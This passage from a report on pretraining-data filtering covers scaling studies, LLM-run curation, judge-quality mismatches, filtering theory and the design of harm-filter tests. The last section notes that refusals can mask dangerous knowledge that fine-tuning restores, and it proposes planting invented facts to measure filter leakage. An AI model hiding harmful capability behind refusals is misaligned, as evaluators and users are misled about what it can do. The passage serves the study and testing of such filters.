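A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. This time they compared the whole pool only with RefinedWeb. For the 1-billion-parameter model, training on the whole pool gave better results than training on RefinedWeb after about one pass when the pool contained 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten passes at 10 billion. The amount of training needed therefore grows faster than the pool, although larger models need less.

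Extending these trends to all 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered data would start to beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest pretraining runs, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁶. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

They estimated this figure twice, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the pool. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes, and the second implies one with roughly 170 trillion parameters. The two estimates agree on the total, but this is only somewhat reassuring because both use the same crossovers. Although the fitted lines match the data almost perfectly, there is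 only one point per model size, and some of the crossovers were themselves extrapolated. The target pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested.

Other limits apply even if the estimate is right. None of the filters used an LLM judge, and a more accurate filter might keep its advantage for longer. The pages date from before 2023 and contain little AI-written text. The researchers did not fine-tune the models or try giving better documents more weight, a compromise between a hard cut and no filter.

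Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important when compute is the bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a rough sense of how much data can matter at small scale. They trained models that combined public designs and public corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in corpora had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model design the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. Broader crawling and better text extraction also contributed to the gain from corpora, so filtering's share of it is unknown.

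### A looser filter run by a language model

Instead of a strict filter or none at all, developers can use a looser filter that makes better choices. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes GC-LLM, in which a language model receives a written description of useful training data and the raw code of a web page, then either turns the page into clean training text or discards it. From the same pool, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as *Nemotron-CC*'s.

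Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters had up to 12.9% lower loss, measured in bits per byte of text, when trained on this larger corpus than on either of the other two. This fits the evidence that DCLM's filter is too strict for many purposes, but it does not support abandoning filters. DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' pool, and 13.5 times that share is only about 28%.

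The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of cut. GC-LLM extracts and rewrites text as well as selecting pages, and cleaner text could lower the loss even if the selection were no better. Extraction alone can have a large effect. The Decoder reports that in the experiment that combined three extraction tools, strict filters left 283 billion tokens for training a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 193 billion from one tool. To separate the two effects, a team could train one model on GC-LLM's text from the pages it kept and another on conventionally extracted text from the same pages.

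To process the whole web, Liang distilled GC-LLM into a series of three small models, which agreed with it on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of pages discarded, because agreement is high whenever most pages get the same decision. The training results are more informative. For the two larger model sizes, filtering with the distilled version lowered the best loss by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. The small models may have averaged out some of GC-LLM's random errors, but differences in extraction or in the amount of text could also explain the improvement.

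### When higher judged quality does not help

A filter can select documents that a judge rates more highly without improving the model trained on them. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested this on two tasks in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba: identifying the topic of a news story and the sentiment of a short text. For each task in each language, a model wrote up to 192 labeled examples and an LLM judge assessed them. The researchers used five methods to select 64 examples each, then trained a small classifier on each selection together with 64 genuine examples.

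| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Judged quality | Accuracy of trained classifier (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64, with no selection | 76.7% | 0.662 | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89.0% | 0.749 | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.737 | 0.128 |
| Remove flagged examples, then choose at random | 83.6% | 0.718 | 0.133 |
| Remove flagged examples, then rank by several checks | 90.4% | 0.746 | 0.163 |

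All four selection methods raised the judge's ratings, but three of them produced slightly worse classifiers than no selection. The researchers ranked the five methods by judged correctness and by classifier accuracy for each combination of task and language. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04.

That average of eight rank correlations has a margin of error of roughly 0.35, because each correlation is based on only five items and varies by about 0.5 through chance alone. In three of the eight combinations, most of the classifiers had collapsed to the same accuracy, so those combinations could not reveal a difference. When Ha Xuan and colleagues left them out, the correlation across the methods' overall averages was 0.50, but five unrelated pairs would produce a correlation at least that high more than a fifth of the time. They also used only one random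 seed. The best classifier came from the method that selected purely by judged quality, which gives little reason to reject judges.

The study shows that a large gain in judged correctness need not measurably improve the trained model. The researchers suspect that the stricter methods removed examples the classifier needed to tell similar categories apart. A general loss of variety doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because the winning selection had the lowest diversity score of the five. With only 64 examples per set, a few unusually helpful ones could decide the outcome, so the result may not extend to millions of web pages.

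### When discarding data helps in theory

Mohri and colleagues also derived a condition for when filtering makes a model's answers more accurate. Suppose the model answers a question according to the statements in its training data that bear on it, and a share P of them is correct. After filtering, the share is

P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × r), where r = share of wrong statements kept ÷ share of correct statements kept.

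Filtering helps if r is below 1, meaning the filter keeps correct statements at a higher rate than wrong ones. With r = 0.5, the correct share rises from 60% to 75%, but if it starts at 94%, it rises only to 97%. In the search of Common Crawl, about 94% of the astronomy pages that took a side supported the right answer, which leaves little to gain. A filter can also do harm if correct answers appear mainly in casual forum posts that the judge underrates. In that case r might be 2, and a correct share of 60% would fall to 43%. The formula overestimates the benefit of filtering because it ignores the value of having more data. For example, it predicts that discarding half the data at random does no damage.

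Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, also account for the amount of data. They study a simple classification problem in which each example is a list of normally distributed numbers and a straight boundary separates two classes. The training labels come from a second boundary, which may differ from the true one. An imperfect selector uses a third boundary to decide which examples to keep, and a linear classifier learns from those. The angles between the boundaries measure the errors. For example, a selector whose boundary is 45 degrees from the true one would misclassify 45/180, or 25%, of examples. They derive the exact test error when the number of examples and the number of features grow large at a fixed ratio.

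They then vary the fraction of data kept, with the selector choosing the hardest examples, those closest to its boundary. Keeping everything works best if data are scarce or if the training labels come from a poor boundary. Discarding most of the data works best only when data are abundant and the labels are good. They also prove that when the kept fraction is fixed, data are abundant and the selector is nearly perfect, the hardest examples are the best choice if the labels are nearly perfect too, and the easiest are best if the labels are poor.

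Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon reached a related conclusion in 2023 for selecting examples before anyone labels them. They selected examples using a weak model that only has to predict labels better than chance, and found that training on the selected examples can sometimes beat training on all of them. They also found that reweighting the selected examples to represent the original pool can be much worse than leaving the selection biased.

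These theories don't apply directly to document filters, because a hard example is not the same as a good document. The closest match is a second version of Dohmatob and colleagues' selector, which also discards any example whose label it disagrees with. How well it removes wrong labels depends on its accuracy and on how often it repeats the labeler's mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of labels are wrong, and the selector is wrong about 10% of examples. If the selector's errors are independent of the labeler's, it keeps 74% of the examples, and 2.7% of those have wrong labels. If it instead repeats 40% of the labeler's mistakes, with the same overall accuracy, it keeps 86%, and 9.3% of those have wrong labels. An LLM judge has the same problem if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the data.

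Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain conflicting results from fine-tuning models for mathematics. On the AIME competition as a whole, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples solved 56.7% of problems, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 solved 53.3%. On the hardest AIME problems, other researchers found that training on 1,000 examples led to a score of 28.4%, and training on a million led to 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model is already strong on most of the problems, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but that it is weak on the hardest ones and needs more data for them. This explanation fits the theory, but it is an interpretation of published results rather than a test, and the training sets differed in source as well as size.

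### Testing a harm filter

Average loss is the wrong measure for a filter meant to keep harmful content out of a model, because such content is too rare to affect the average much. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, the audit implied that about 190,000 of the flagged documents were severe, or 0.04% of the corpus. If removing them all raised a model's loss on such documents by a full point, a very large change, average loss would rise by only 0.0004 on test text containing the same share of them.

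A harm filter may matter more for models that are better at absorbing unfiltered data. In Mohri and colleagues' explanation, large models tolerate junk because they can represent bad text separately without predicting other text less well. A model that does this with instructions for making a weapon has still learned the instructions.

To test a harm filter, the team should measure at least two things in the model trained at each cutoff. The first is what the filter should prevent, such as compliance with harmful requests or knowledge of a dangerous subject. The team should measure this before and after further fine-tuning, because refusals can hide knowledge that fine-tuning brings back. The second is ability in nearby harmless subjects, such as chemical safety, where false alarms do the most damage.

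A stricter cutoff may not make the trained model safer. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on documents with a harm score of 0 complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw data. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Kenneth Li and colleagues that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations of toxicity, which makes toxic behavior easier to remove later. That argument applies more to attitudes and tone than to dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn to refuse requests for a nerve gas recipe without having seen a working one.

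Reddy and colleagues' comparison of cuts doesn't show how strict a harm filter should be, because most of the removals beyond about 5% were probably random. A clearer experiment would train models on three datasets at each cut: the pool without the flagged documents, the pool without an equal number of random documents from the same genres, and the full pool. Comparing models trained on the first two would show the effect of removing harmful content, and comparing models trained on the last two would show the effect of losing text from those genres.

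Such a test needs many prompts. With compliance rates near 40% and 500 harmful requests per model, the difference between two models' compliance rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true difference of 5 points. With 2,000 requests per model, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs.

Small test models are also less useful for harm filters than for quality filters. If a model is too small to answer questions about a dangerous subject whatever its training data, every cutoff will look equally safe. One partial solution is to plant invented facts, simple enough for a small model to learn, in documents of the kind the filter should remove. By varying how many documents contain each fact and testing whether the trained model can reproduce it, the team can find out how many documents the filter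 can miss before the model learns the fact.
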